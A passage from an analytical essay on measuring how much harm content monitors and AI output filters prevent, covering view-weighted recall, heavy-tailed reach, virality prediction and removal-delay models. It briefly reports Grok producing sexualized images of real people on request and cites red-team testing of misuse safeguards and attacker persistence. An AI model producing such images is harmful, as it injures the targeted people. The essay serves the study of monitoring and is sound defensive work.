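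The ranking became unreliable when massive customers made up about 2% or less of all customers but brought in 60% or more of the revenue. It stayed fairly reliable when they brought in less than about 40% of the revenue or made up at least 5% of customers. These limits come from one simulated business case, so they are a rough guide at best. The thousand outputs in the table, with 1% of items drawing 90% of views, fall well within the unreliable range. But the same experiments give some support to ordinary accuracy figures, because the ranking mostly stayed reliable when costs varied a good deal from case to case but a few very large ones did not dominate.

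When the conditions don't hold, recall still measures what Wei and colleagues call moderation "thoroughness". Regulators have good reason to ask for recall if they want to know whether a company enforces its rules consistently, including for victims whose cases never go viral.

### Does harm grow with views?

So far, V has been severity times views. Platforms often make a similar assumption. Facebook (2019) explained its choice of metric by saying, "The way content causes harm on the internet is by being seen." Meta's *Prevalence*, which describes how the company now measures violating content, assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views. For fake accounts, however, it assumes that impact is proportional to the number of active accounts, even if nobody sees them.

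Halevy and his co-authors point out that violations differ in severity and that some viewers suffer more than others from the same post. A plain count of views misses both differences. The formula can include them, since V can be any estimate of harm, but the estimate has to suit the kind of content.

#### Deceptive videos

For deception aimed at the public, weighting by views is a reasonable start, because each new viewer of a fake news clip is another person who may believe it. Severity is then the average effect per viewer. If every fake fooled the same share of its audience, that share would cancel out of H, so an evaluator only needs to know the relative severity of the fakes.

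Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured both the persuasive effect and the reach of headlines about COVID-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes their method. They showed 130 headlines to thousands of people in randomized experiments and recorded how each one changed people's intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, and combined each prediction with the number of users who had seen the link.

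Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation did more harm per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines, but they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, says the flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user, and the unflagged skeptical links by 2.28. On these figures, removing every flagged link before anyone saw it would have prevented about 2% of the combined harm. A single Chicago Tribune story about a doctor who died after being vaccinated drew more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together.

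Most of that gap reflects policy, since a fact-checker has no grounds to flag an accurate story with a suggestive headline. Facebook also demotes false news, so the observed views may understate V for the flagged links, but only a very large correction would close a 46-fold gap.

#### Intimate images

The picture of the former colleague from the first section may do most of its damage through a few viewers. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australians who had been victims of sexualized deepfakes and 10 people who had made or shared them. One victim, Taylor, found that one of her managers was following a fake OnlyFans page in her name and thought it was her side business. Kim, who lives in a small town, said her mother received messages about the images. Several people worried about employers or future partners. Participants often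 described the fear of exposure as just as consequential as actual circulation, and some suffered from threats alone.

Many of these images never reach a public feed. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, a companion interview study, found that perpetrators most often sent the images by direct message to the victim, her friends or family, or their own friends. Samples this small cannot show how common each route is, and people who post to large anonymous forums may be less likely to agree to an interview. But the interviews do show that an image with 12 views can be among the most harmful in a dataset.

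A better V for such images would start with a fixed amount for the image's existence and add more for each viewer, with much greater weight for people who know the victim. The weights also change S. Suppose 40 acquaintances and 4,000 strangers would see a picture, the acquaintances see it first, and each acquaintance's view does as much harm as 500 strangers' views. A platform that removes the picture after the first 40 views has prevented 99% of the viewing, but only about 17% of the harm that comes from being seen. (The weight of 500 is invented, and any real figure would be a moral judgment as much as a measurement.)

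Counting victims may be more practical than guessing such weights. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March 2026 in which Grok made an image on X. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for sexualized imagery of a real person and Grok complied. In 85.9% of these, the user targeted one person, so a platform could measure the share of targeted people for whom it blocked every image. This is a harder test than recall because a filter that catches 95% of images still has about a 64% chance of missing at least one of 20 images of the same woman, assuming its misses are independent.

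About 23% of the targets appeared to be private individuals, though the model that sorted people into roles matched the researchers' own labels only about half the time. Total audience may be a fairer measure of harm for celebrities, because most of their viewers are strangers, but it probably isn't for private individuals. In both cases, prevention has to come early on Grok. The system creates an image and posts it publicly in the same step, so a monitor that reviews images only after posting can't stop them from becoming public.

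#### Dangerous instructions

One reader may be enough to cause harm with instructions for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected yearly harm from each kind of misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. The equation has no term for how many people view an output. The closest equivalent is a multiplier for how freely people can access the model as a whole, which is higher for a model that anyone can download than for one restricted to trusted users.

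Calculations of harm prevented also subtract the harm that attackers would do without AI. Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, each of which would cause $5 million in damage if it succeeded. If 0.2% succeed without AI, 1% with an unmonitored model and 0.4% with a monitored one, the expected annual damage is $2 million, $10 million and $4 million respectively. The unmonitored model adds $8 million and the monitored one $2 million, so the monitor prevents 75% of the harm due to AI. Its recall could be well above or below 75%, depending on which answers it stopped and how much the attackers needed them.

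If someone posts the instructions publicly, reach still matters, but only because some readers might act on them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts and suggests, based on its models, that AI can increase both, along with the chance of success and the damage per attack. A million curious viewers might add fewer attackers than one private chat with a person who already has a target. The person who asked for the instructions is usually the most likely to use them, and has them as soon as the answer arrives.

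For this kind of content, weighting recall by severity therefore gives a better estimate of the harm prevented than any weighting by views. An evaluator estimates how much each answer would help an attacker, adds up the severity of the answers the monitor stopped, and divides by the total severity of all the harmful answers. Suppose 990 of 1,000 harmful answers contain little beyond textbook material and have a severity of 1, while the other ten help an attacker overcome a real obstacle and have a severity of 1,000. A filter that stops the 990 and misses the ten has a recall of 99% but prevents only about 9% of the harm. Each answer has one reader, so weighting by views would also give 99%. If one of the textbook answers went viral as a curiosity, weighting by views would make it look like the most dangerous item in the set.

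Adding up severities can misstate the harm prevented, because an attack may need several answers. In the cyber model that Anterola and colleagues use, an attacker must get through every phase of an attack, and the chance of success is the product of the chances for each phase. So blocking one indispensable answer could stop the whole attack, while blocking nine that the attacker can easily find elsewhere might prevent no harm.

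The harm prevented also depends on attackers' persistence, since someone who gets a refusal can try again. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) proposes having a team of testers try to evade a model's safeguards and recording how many harmful requests they get answered as they spend more time. The developer compares the time testers need with how long real attackers would probably keep trying, and estimates the expected harm that remains. A safeguard that can eventually be evaded can still pass if few attackers would keep trying for that long.

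This approach also counts the harm that deployment monitors prevent after an attacker has already received some answers. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of work toward large-scale harm. If an attacker needs new answers throughout that time, a monitor that detects the pattern on the third day and triggers a ban may still prevent most of the harm, even though it stopped none of the first answers.

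## Why a few outputs carry most of the views

In the comparison of four monitors, ten of the 1,000 harmful outputs received 90% of the views. That example was hypothetical, but views on real platforms can be about as unequal. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large cases make up much of the total. For example, adding a platform's most-watched video to a sample of 500 ordinary videos can raise the average view count more than a thousandfold. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so the average height of 500 people barely changes when the tallest person in the world is added to the group.

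### Measured view counts

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Shorter Is Different*, counted the first-week views of 248 million videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. They compared these with the views of 4.7 million videos from the same two weeks on Bilibili, a Chinese site for longer videos. Both samples leave out videos that nobody watched.

| | Kuaishou | Bilibili |
|---|---|---|
| Share of views held by the top 0.01% of videos | 22.7% | 6.8% |
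| Share held by the top 0.1% | 58.8% | 28.9% |
| Share held by the bottom 80% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Videos with ten views or fewer | 36.1% | 15.9% |

On these figures, an average video in Kuaishou's top 0.01% drew as many views as about 113,000 average videos from the bottom 80% combined. If all these videos were equally harmful per view, a monitor that caught the 113,000 and missed the top video would have almost perfect recall but prevent only half the harm.

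TikTok looks similar, though the available figures are less detailed. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how the platform numbers its posts and used this to collect nearly every post still available from one hour in April 2024. The 5.2 million posts averaged 2,533 views, but the most common view count was about 100. Users had created about 12 million posts in that hour, and many had since been deleted, made private or held back by moderators. The data therefore don't include how far the removed posts had spread, which an evaluator of monitors would most like to know.

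The way researchers collect videos also affects how concentrated a platform's views appear. *SILC* (2026), a paper on video delivery, used 2.65 million TikTok videos from user-donated data and found that the top 20% had 80% of the views. On Kuaishou, the top 20% had more than 98%. Much of that gap probably comes from sampling, because videos that hardly anyone watches rarely turn up in donated viewing data. *WhichTok?* (2026) compared three tools for collecting TikTok data and found that Apify returned videos with higher view counts than the other two for the same kinds of search. An evaluator who borrows a published concentration figure should check how the researchers collected the videos.

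### Broadcasts and chains of sharing

*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) studied how links spread in about a billion Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012. A cascade was a user's post linking to a video, picture, news story or petition, plus all the reposts that followed. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts. About one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

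The researchers described a cascade's shape by its structural virality, which they defined as the average number of repost links between two of its posts. If 99 people all repost directly from one account, most pairs of posts are two links apart and the structural virality is 1.98. If each person instead reposts from the one before, in a single chain, it is about 34.

Real cascades of similar size ranged from nearly pure broadcasts to long branching trees, but most were close to broadcasts. Even among pictures and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions spread more from person to person, with a median between 7 and 8. For pictures and videos, size had essentially no correlation with structural virality, and Goel and his co-authors concluded that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest broadcast. *A Survey of Information Cascade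 Analysis* (2020) gives similar values for Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, where the median rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 as cascades grew toward 3,000 posts.

On this evidence, a harmful picture's reach depends heavily on whether an account with a large audience happens to share it. A developer's filter checks the picture before anyone has shared it. On short-video apps, the recommendation system is often what brings a video to a large audience. About 90% of the videos people watch on Kuaishou come from its recommendations. Repost trees capture little of this spread, so the Twitter results may not describe these apps well.

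### Whether AI-generated posts spread further

Several studies have found that AI-generated posts get somewhat more attention than others. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 misleading posts on X that had received a Community Note, a correction written and rated by users. The AI-generated posts were significantly more likely to go viral than the rest, even though they came more often from smaller accounts.

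In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) looked instead at the posts with the most engagement. They collected about 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with misleading images or videos, and called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for that month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common among viral video posts as among all video posts. Real images with false captions were 0.91 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts.

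Studies of other platforms found comparable results. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that TikTok users shared posts with synthetic imagery about 1.15 times as often as other posts in its sample of search results. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) found a similar association on LinkedIn. It also cites earlier research in which labels disclosing AI content reduced engagement on TikTok.

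Both X datasets contain only posts that somebody wrote a note about, so they omit convincing fakes that nobody questioned. An advantage of 15% or 56% is also small when one video can get 100,000 times as many views as another. For estimating harm prevented, the overall inequality of reach therefore matters far more than whether AI made the item.

### The Pareto formula

The Pareto distribution is a simple model of heavy tails. In it, the share of items whose reach exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest reach and a describes how quickly large items become rare. A lower a means a heavier tail. When a is greater than 1, the top fraction p of items holds this share of all views:

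share of views = p^((a−1)/a)

The formula follows in three steps.

1. The cutoff for the top fraction p is the reach x at which (m/x)^a = p, so x = m × p^(−1/a).
2. In a Pareto distribution, the items above any cutoff average a/(a−1) times that cutoff. The top items therefore average a/(a−1) × m × p^(−1/a), and all items together average a/(a−1) × m.
3. The top group's share of views is its share of items times its average reach, divided by the overall average. Most terms cancel, leaving p × p^(−1/a), which equals p^((a−1)/a).

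When a = 1.2, the exponent is 0.2/1.2, or one-sixth, so the top 1% of items get 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of the views. When a = 2, the exponent is one-half and their share falls to 10%.

| a | Views held by the top 1% | Views held by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 66% | 53% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |

Many papers report the exponent of the density curve, which is a + 1, so 1 must be subtracted before using the formula. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) gives exponents of 2.1 to 2.2 for the larger cascades of photo sharing on Facebook. That corresponds to an a of 1.1 to 1.2, so the top 1% of those larger cascades would hold roughly half to two-thirds of their reshares. Using 2.1 as a would mistakenly give 9%.

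Real data also differ from the model. On Kuaishou, the share of views held by the top 0.1% of videos implies an a of about 1.08. With that a, the top 0.01% should hold 49% of views, but they held 22.7%, perhaps because no video can reach more people than the app has users. When a platform publishes measured shares, an evaluator should use those instead of the formula.

### What heavy tails do to a test

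Recall counts each item once, so heavy tails don't distort it, and the usual margin of error for a percentage still applies. Heavy tails cause problems when an evaluator uses a test to estimate harm.

The most basic problem is that the test set may contain none of the most-viewed items. Suppose views of harmful outputs were as concentrated as views of videos on Kuaishou, where the top 0.1% of videos get 58.8% of the views. A random sample of 500 harmful outputs has a 61% chance of including none from the top 0.1%. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in instant mode produced 685 violating images. Even if those had been a random sample of what users would go on to post, the chance of including none of the top 0.1% would be about 50%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 100,000 to expect 100 of them, which would be enough to roughly estimate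 recall on that group.

Averages over missed items are also unstable. A small calculation with invented numbers shows how badly they can mislead.

1. Suppose that of every 1,000 items a monitor misses, 999 get 1,000 views each and one gets a million. The true average is 1,999 views per miss.
2. An evaluator picks 500 misses at random, averages their views and calculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
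3. There is a 61% chance that the sample contains no big item. Every miss then has 1,000 views, so the estimate is half the true value. The interval has no width at all, because the sample shows no variation.
4. There is a 30% chance that the sample contains exactly one big item. The estimate is then 2,998, and the interval runs from about −900 to 6,900. That one miss accounts for two-thirds of all the views in the sample, more than the other 499 together.
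5. There is a 9% chance of two or more big items, and the estimate is then at least two and a half times too high.

The interval should contain the true average 95% of the time, but here it does only about 39% of the time. The most likely result, a low estimate with no sign of uncertainty, is also the most misleading. Bootstrapping, a common way of estimating uncertainty by resampling the data, wouldn't help because it can't produce a big item that the sample lacks.

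Collecting more data reduces error more slowly than usual. With ordinary data, an evaluator can halve the typical error of an average by making the sample four times as large. With a Pareto distribution and a = 1.2, the sample has to be about 64 times as large, because the error shrinks with the sixth root of the sample size instead of the square root. No item has unlimited reach, so the usual rule eventually applies, but only once the sample includes many of the largest items. A platform with view counts can avoid much of this problem by checking its most-viewed items directly instead of relying on a random sample to include them.

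### Can anyone recognize a viral item early?

If a monitor could predict which items would spread, it could apply a stricter threshold to them or send them to reviewers first. Two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether such predictions are possible.

Cheng and colleagues were more optimistic about predicting spread. They studied 150,572 photos that were posted publicly on Facebook in June 2013 and reshared at least five times. After a photo's first five reshares, their model predicted whether the photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The model was right 79.5% of the time.

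Most of that success came from timing features, such as how quickly the first reshares arrived, which gave 78.0% accuracy by themselves. Features of the original poster gave 63.7%, and features of the photo and its caption only 55.8%. Prediction also improved as cascades grew. It was easier to tell whether a photo with 25 reshares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried the harder task of predicting how many retweets a tweet would get using only what was known before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to popular English-language websites. They scored models by R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that a model explains. Content features, even with the past success of the same link, explained less than 5%. Basic facts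 about the user, such as follower count, raised this to nearly 20%. Adding the user's average past retweets raised it to 42%, or 48% for tweets with complete data, and further features barely helped.

The researchers then simulated cascades on a network resembling Twitter to see whether better data could make forecasts much more accurate. In principle, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could do much better, but only if all items were about equally appealing. Slight differences in appeal between items, or small errors in judging an item's appeal, substantially lowered the best possible accuracy. The researchers concluded that, in practice, forecasts probably can't be much more accurate than theirs.

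Much of the conflict comes from the two teams asking different questions. Martin and his co-authors call Cheng's method "peeking" because it uses an item's early success to predict its later success. Both teams agree that content alone reveals very little about whether an item will succeed, but they disagree about what counts as a fair test. Cheng's team chose a task with evenly balanced outcomes because almost all cascades are small, and a model could otherwise score well by always predicting failure. Martin's team argues that balanced tasks remove the inequality that makes real forecasting hard.

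That objection matters for monitoring. A photo with ten reshares must double its count ten times to pass 10,000. If about half of cascades double at each stage, only about one in 1,000 such photos will get that far. Predicting the next doubling with 80% accuracy is useful for deciding what to review next, but it doesn't identify in advance which photo will pass 10,000.

An output filter is in the worst position to make such forecasts, because it acts when only the request and the content are available, and the developer usually doesn't know which account will post the result. A platform can also use early sharing to forecast views, as does the model for Facebook posts described in *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (Haimovich, Karamshuk and colleagues, 2022). But the longer the platform watches a post, the more of its audience has already seen it.

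Both prediction studies also predate short video becoming dominant. Chen and colleagues found that the popularity of a single creator's videos varied more on Kuaishou than on Bilibili, and that ordinary creators had a better chance of a hit on Kuaishou. The poster's record, the best predictor Martin's team had, may therefore be less informative on short-video apps.

### Do monitors miss the items that spread furthest?

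A monitor prevents less harm than its recall suggests if it misses widely spread items more often than others. There are plausible reasons to expect this. New kinds of content may attract attention and also differ from the monitor's training data. Irony can amuse an audience and make content harder to classify correctly. People who want an audience may learn to post content that only just complies with the rules. The evidence for these mechanisms is thin, though better for some than for others.

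The evidence is strongest for novelty. Chrysidis and colleagues tested how well six systems could identify AI-generated images, which is a different task from detecting harm. They used about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-generated and half real. Recall for RINE, a specialized detector, fell from 75% on images from early 2023 to 39% on images from late 2025. For Gemma 3, a general-purpose model from Google, it fell from 82% to 62%. False positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the change was mainly that the systems missed more images from newer generators. The researchers did not report whether the missed images had spread further than the caught ones, although their dataset includes the engagement counts needed to compare them.

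Monitors could also miss widely shared outputs more often because those outputs get copied and edited. *Evolution of Detection Performance throughout the Online Lifespan of Synthetic Images* (2024) collected different online versions of the same synthetic images and found that most detectors did worse the longer an image had been online. An image that spreads widely has more chances to be cropped, captioned and compressed in ways that hide the signs a detector relies on. In that case, the spread causes the misses, and the first copy may have been easy to catch. The study also found that searching for earlier versions of an image kept detection near its initial level. This method might help most with popular images, since there are more copies of them to find.

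These studies give only indirect evidence about irony and borderline content. Drolsbach and colleagues found that AI-generated misinformation was more often entertaining and positive in tone than other misinformation, and more likely to go viral. A monitor that looks for hostility might well let it through, but they did not test any monitor. An AI model, whose ratings human coders largely agreed with, also rated it less believable and less harmful. Some of the extra views may therefore go to items that do less harm per view.

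Other evidence suggests that the link could be weak or even run the other way. If reach depends mostly on who shares an item, as the Twitter data suggest, a filter's mistakes about content may have little to do with reach. Cheng and colleagues found that separate postings of the same photo on Facebook produced cascades of very different sizes, although a content filter would treat identical copies alike. Popular posts also attract more user reports and repeat reviews, so platforms are more likely to detect them eventually.

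News coverage can't show whether monitors are more likely to miss items that go viral, because journalists rarely write about a missed item that only 12 people saw. The fake raid video with 4 million views became known because it spread. A list of famous failures would consist of viral items even if monitors missed items at random.

None of these studies sorted harmful items by reach and compared a monitor's recall across the groups. This comparison is hard to make because a monitor that removes an item early also keeps its view count low. If an evaluator sorts items by the views they received, the caught items will cluster at the bottom and the missed items at the top, even if the monitor is equally good at catching items that would have spread widely and items that wouldn't have. A fairer test would run the monitor on items that had already spread without interference, or temporarily record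 what it flags without removing anything. The second option is hard to justify for seriously harmful material.

Until somebody publishes such a comparison, an evaluator can still calculate how much its result would matter. Suppose a filter has 95% recall on ordinary items, and the top 0.1% of harmful items would draw 58.8% of the views, as on Kuaishou. If recall on the top group is also 95%, the filter prevents 95% of the views. If recall on that group is 80%, the filter prevents about 86%, and if it is 50%, about 69%. Even in the last case, overall recall falls by less than 0.05 percentage points, too little for an ordinary accuracy test to detect.

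## How much harm remains when a monitor acts late

A monitor that acts late prevents little harm, even if it catches the most viral items, because the remaining share (S) is small. To estimate S from the delay, an evaluator needs to know how quickly attention fades.

### Exponential decay

The simplest assumption is that attention fades like radioactivity. An item collects half of its eventual engagement in one half-life, half of the rest in the next, and so on:

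S = 2^(−delay/half-life)

If a post has a half-life of two hours and a platform removes it after six, three half-lives have passed, so S is 2^(−3), or 12.5%.

*The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) quotes half-lives of 24 minutes for Twitter (now X), 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The table applies the formula to these figures.

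| | Half-life | S after 1 hour | S after 6 hours | S after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 18% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | 9% | 0.007% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 81% | 44% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 99.7% | 98% | 92% |

By these estimates, removing a post after a day would prevent no harm on Twitter or Facebook but a great deal on YouTube. However, the half-lives are unreliable, and the exponential formula is even less reliable.

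### Where the half-lives come from

The four figures come from the 2023 edition of a compilation that Scott Graffius updates regularly, mainly for marketers. Early editions relied on other people's articles. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2021) cited a company blog for Facebook and a 2010 Business Insider item for YouTube. The newest edition (Graffius, 2026) pools more than 5.6 million posts from many kinds of sources, including commercial datasets. It reports half-lives of 52 minutes for X, 86 minutes for Facebook, 18.3 hours for Instagram, 10.6 days for YouTube and zero minutes for TikTok. A half-life of zero would make S zero after any delay, but the edition makes exceptions for TikTok videos that go viral, which are the ones an evaluator most needs to know about.

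Researchers have made more careful measurements for some platforms. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked about 5,000 tweets, recording each one's view count 1,000 times over eleven hours and again after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its first-day views, more than three times the 24 minutes in the table. With this half-life, the formula gives an S of 59% after one hour instead of 18%. But the median tweet in the team's larger sample had only seven views after half an hour, so the result may not hold for tweets that spread widely.

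Edelson and colleagues followed 2.6 million Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages in the summer of 2023. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook’s content moderation ‘happens too late,’ says new Northeastern research* (2025), and posts had collected 83.5% of their engagement after 48 hours. Engagement came sooner in an earlier sample of US news posts. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) found that those posts collected 90% of their engagement within 30 hours.

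Half-life estimates differ most for YouTube. Sargsyan, Dutta and Pfeffer (2025), in *Half-life of Youtube News Videos*, tracked more than 48,000 news videos from 75 countries and found an average half-life of 7.3 hours, compared with Graffius's 10.6 days for YouTube as a whole. Part of the gap is real, because news goes out of date quickly. But the study counted only the views from each video's first 24 hours, so the measured half-life could not exceed a day.

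### Power-law decay

The exponential formula fails because attention drops quickly at first and then lingers. If Facebook posts decayed exponentially with a half-life of three hours, 0.0015% of their engagement would still be to come after 48 hours. The measured figure is 16.5%, about 10,000 times as much. Some of this difference arises because the average mixes short-lived and long-lived posts, but an evaluator who applies one half-life to every post makes the same mistake. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) tracked 94,009 Weibo posts and found a similar pattern, with new reads falling sharply in the first four hours and then settling at a much lower level.

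A power law describes this pattern better than exponential decay does. Under a power law, the remaining share halves each time the item's age grows by a fixed multiple, rather than each time a fixed number of minutes passes, so each halving takes much longer than the one before.

Pfeffer and his co-authors found that a tweet gained new views at a rate roughly proportional to 1 divided by its age. At that rate, a tweet gains as many views between hours 1 and 2 as between hours 12 and 24. The total keeps rising, so the half-life depends on when researchers stop counting. For example, if a post's views grow with the logarithm of 1 plus its age in minutes, its half-life is 37 minutes when they count for one day and 99 minutes when they count for a week.

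*SEISMIC* (Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2015) estimated how long people take to retweet something after it reaches them. The rate was roughly constant for five minutes and then fell as a power of time, with an exponent of 1.242. On that curve, half of all reactions come within about 36 minutes, but a fifth come after more than a day. The researchers fitted the curve to only 15 tweets, so the exact exponent is uncertain. Their wider data also have a long tail, with tweets that had at least 50 retweets getting a quarter of them after the first six hours.

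An evaluator with access to a platform's data can measure S directly from the engagement histories of similar items that nobody removed, instead of choosing a curve. The evaluator has to find S for each item before averaging, because using the average delay can give a badly wrong result. Suppose engagement with each of two posts decays exponentially with a half-life of three hours, and a platform removes one post after an hour and the other after 47 hours. The average delay is 24 hours, which would give an S of 0.4%. However, S is 79% for the first post and almost zero for the second, so the true average is about 40%.

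### Posts that trigger further posts

People who see a post may repost it or write their own version, and those posts can prompt more. A single decay curve leaves this out because it fixes an item's audience in advance. Schneider and Rizoiu model the spread with a self-exciting process, in which each event makes further events more likely. This type of model was first used for earthquakes. They call the posts that a post triggers its "offspring". Their calculation has six steps.

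1. **The rate of new offspring.** A post by someone with m followers triggers direct offspring at a rate that depends on the post's age, τ:

   φ(τ) = κ × m^β × (τ + c)^−(1+θ)

κ is how engaging the post is, β is how strongly the number of followers matters, and θ is how quickly people forget the post. The constant c, which the researchers set at 30 seconds, keeps the rate finite at the start. The formula is a power law, which *Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016) found consistently outperformed two alternatives in models of this kind.

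2. **Expected direct offspring, n∗.** Adding up this rate over all time, and averaging over users with different numbers of followers, gives the number of direct offspring a post can expect. It resembles the basic reproduction number of an infectious disease. The model requires n∗ to be below 1, so that every cascade eventually dies out.

3. **Direct offspring before removal, n∗Δ.** (This is one symbol, not a product.) If a platform removes the post after a delay of Δ, it produces no more offspring. The share of direct offspring still to come at that moment is (c/(c + Δ))^θ, so:

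   n∗Δ = n∗ × [1 − (c/(c + Δ))^θ]

4. **The whole cascade without removal.** One post has n∗ direct offspring, which together have n∗² offspring, and so on. Counting the original, the total is 1 + n∗ + n∗² + …, which equals 1/(1 − n∗).

5. **The whole cascade with removal.** Schneider and Rizoiu assume that the platform also removes every harmful offspring, each at the same delay after its own publication. Every post then has n∗Δ direct offspring instead of n∗, and the total is 1/(1 − n∗Δ).

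6. **Harm reduction.** The share of posts avoided is 1 minus the second total divided by the first, which simplifies to:

   harm reduction = (n∗ − n∗Δ)/(1 − n∗Δ)

When the monitor catches a cascade's original post, this result replaces S for that cascade in the formula for harm prevented (H). It measures harm by the number of posts, so a repost that ten people saw counts as much as one that a million saw.

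### Two hashtags at 24 hours

The researchers applied the model to tweets from the second half of 2022. They collected 479,051 posts with #climatescam, a hashtag common in climate change denial, and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst, which people used in debates about immigration and foreign policy. They repeatedly estimated n∗ and the half-life (the time a post takes to produce half of its direct offspring) over the period and reported the medians.

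For #climatescam, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.5 minutes. In this model, the half-life equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1), so θ must be about 0.25. The share of direct offspring still to come then halves roughly each time the post's age grows sixteenfold. It is a half after 7.5 minutes, a quarter after about two hours, and an eighth after about 34 hours. After 24 hours, the share is 13.6%, so an average post has already produced 0.75 × 0.864 = 0.648 direct offspring, and the harm reduction is (0.75 − 0.648)/(1 − 0.648), or 29%.

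| | #climatescam | #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| Expected direct offspring (n∗) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Half-life | 7.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Direct offspring still to come after 24 hours | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| Direct offspring before removal (n∗Δ) | 0.648 | 0.355 |
| Posts in the average cascade without removal | 4.00 | 1.79 |
| Posts in the average cascade with removal | 2.84 | 1.55 |
| Harm reduction | 29% | 13% |

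With an exponential curve and the same half-lives, the reduction at 24 hours would be practically zero for both.

Late removal helps more with #climatescam, even though its posts produce their offspring sooner, because the benefit compounds over generations. Removing #climatescam posts after 24 hours cuts the first generation of offspring by 13.6%. Each remaining post also has 13.6% fewer offspring, so the second generation shrinks by 25%, the third by 36% and the fourth by 44%. In an article on Inforrm, a media law blog, the two researchers explain that moderation works when it "breaks the word-of-mouth cycle". For #americafirst, the cut in each generation is deeper, but there are few later generations. Posts in the second generation or beyond make up only 19% of an average #americafirst cascade, compared with 56% of an average #climatescam one.

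The formula also widens the gap by including the original post in both totals, even though late removal can't prevent a post that is already online. The original makes up a quarter of the average #climatescam cascade and more than half of the average #americafirst one. If an evaluator counts only the offspring, the reductions are 39% for #climatescam and 30% for #americafirst.

These results depend heavily on the far end of the power-law curve, where evidence is scarce. According to the curve, 43% of the direct offspring that removal after 24 hours prevents for #climatescam, and half for #americafirst, would have appeared more than 30 days after the post. If posts stopped producing offspring after 30 days, the reduction would fall from 29% to about 17% for #climatescam and from 13% to about 7% for #americafirst. About a third of the tweets that Pfeffer's team rechecked gained more than 10%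 in views between the first day and the third, but three days of data can't confirm that posts keep producing offspring for months.

The model also assumes that harmful and harmless posts about a topic spread in the same way. The Digital Services Act does not set the 24-hour removal deadline that Schneider and Rizoiu attribute to EU rules. It requires platforms to act "expeditiously", as Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. Earlier national laws, such as Germany's, did set a 24-hour limit for obviously illegal content. Such deadlines usually run from when someone notifies the platform, whereas Δ runs from publication. If a post circulates for three days before anyone reports it, the delay can be four days even when the platform meets a 24-hour deadline.

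### When the copies stay up

Most of the benefit comes from the fifth step's assumption that the platform also removes every harmful offspring. Schneider and Rizoiu do not report the benefit without this assumption, but their parameters are enough to calculate it.

Suppose the platform removes only the original. The original still has n∗Δ direct offspring before removal, but each of these now starts a full cascade of 1/(1 − n∗) posts. The total is therefore 1 + n∗Δ/(1 − n∗). Dividing this by the total without removal, 1/(1 − n∗), and subtracting the result from 1 gives:

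harm reduction, original only = n∗ − n∗Δ

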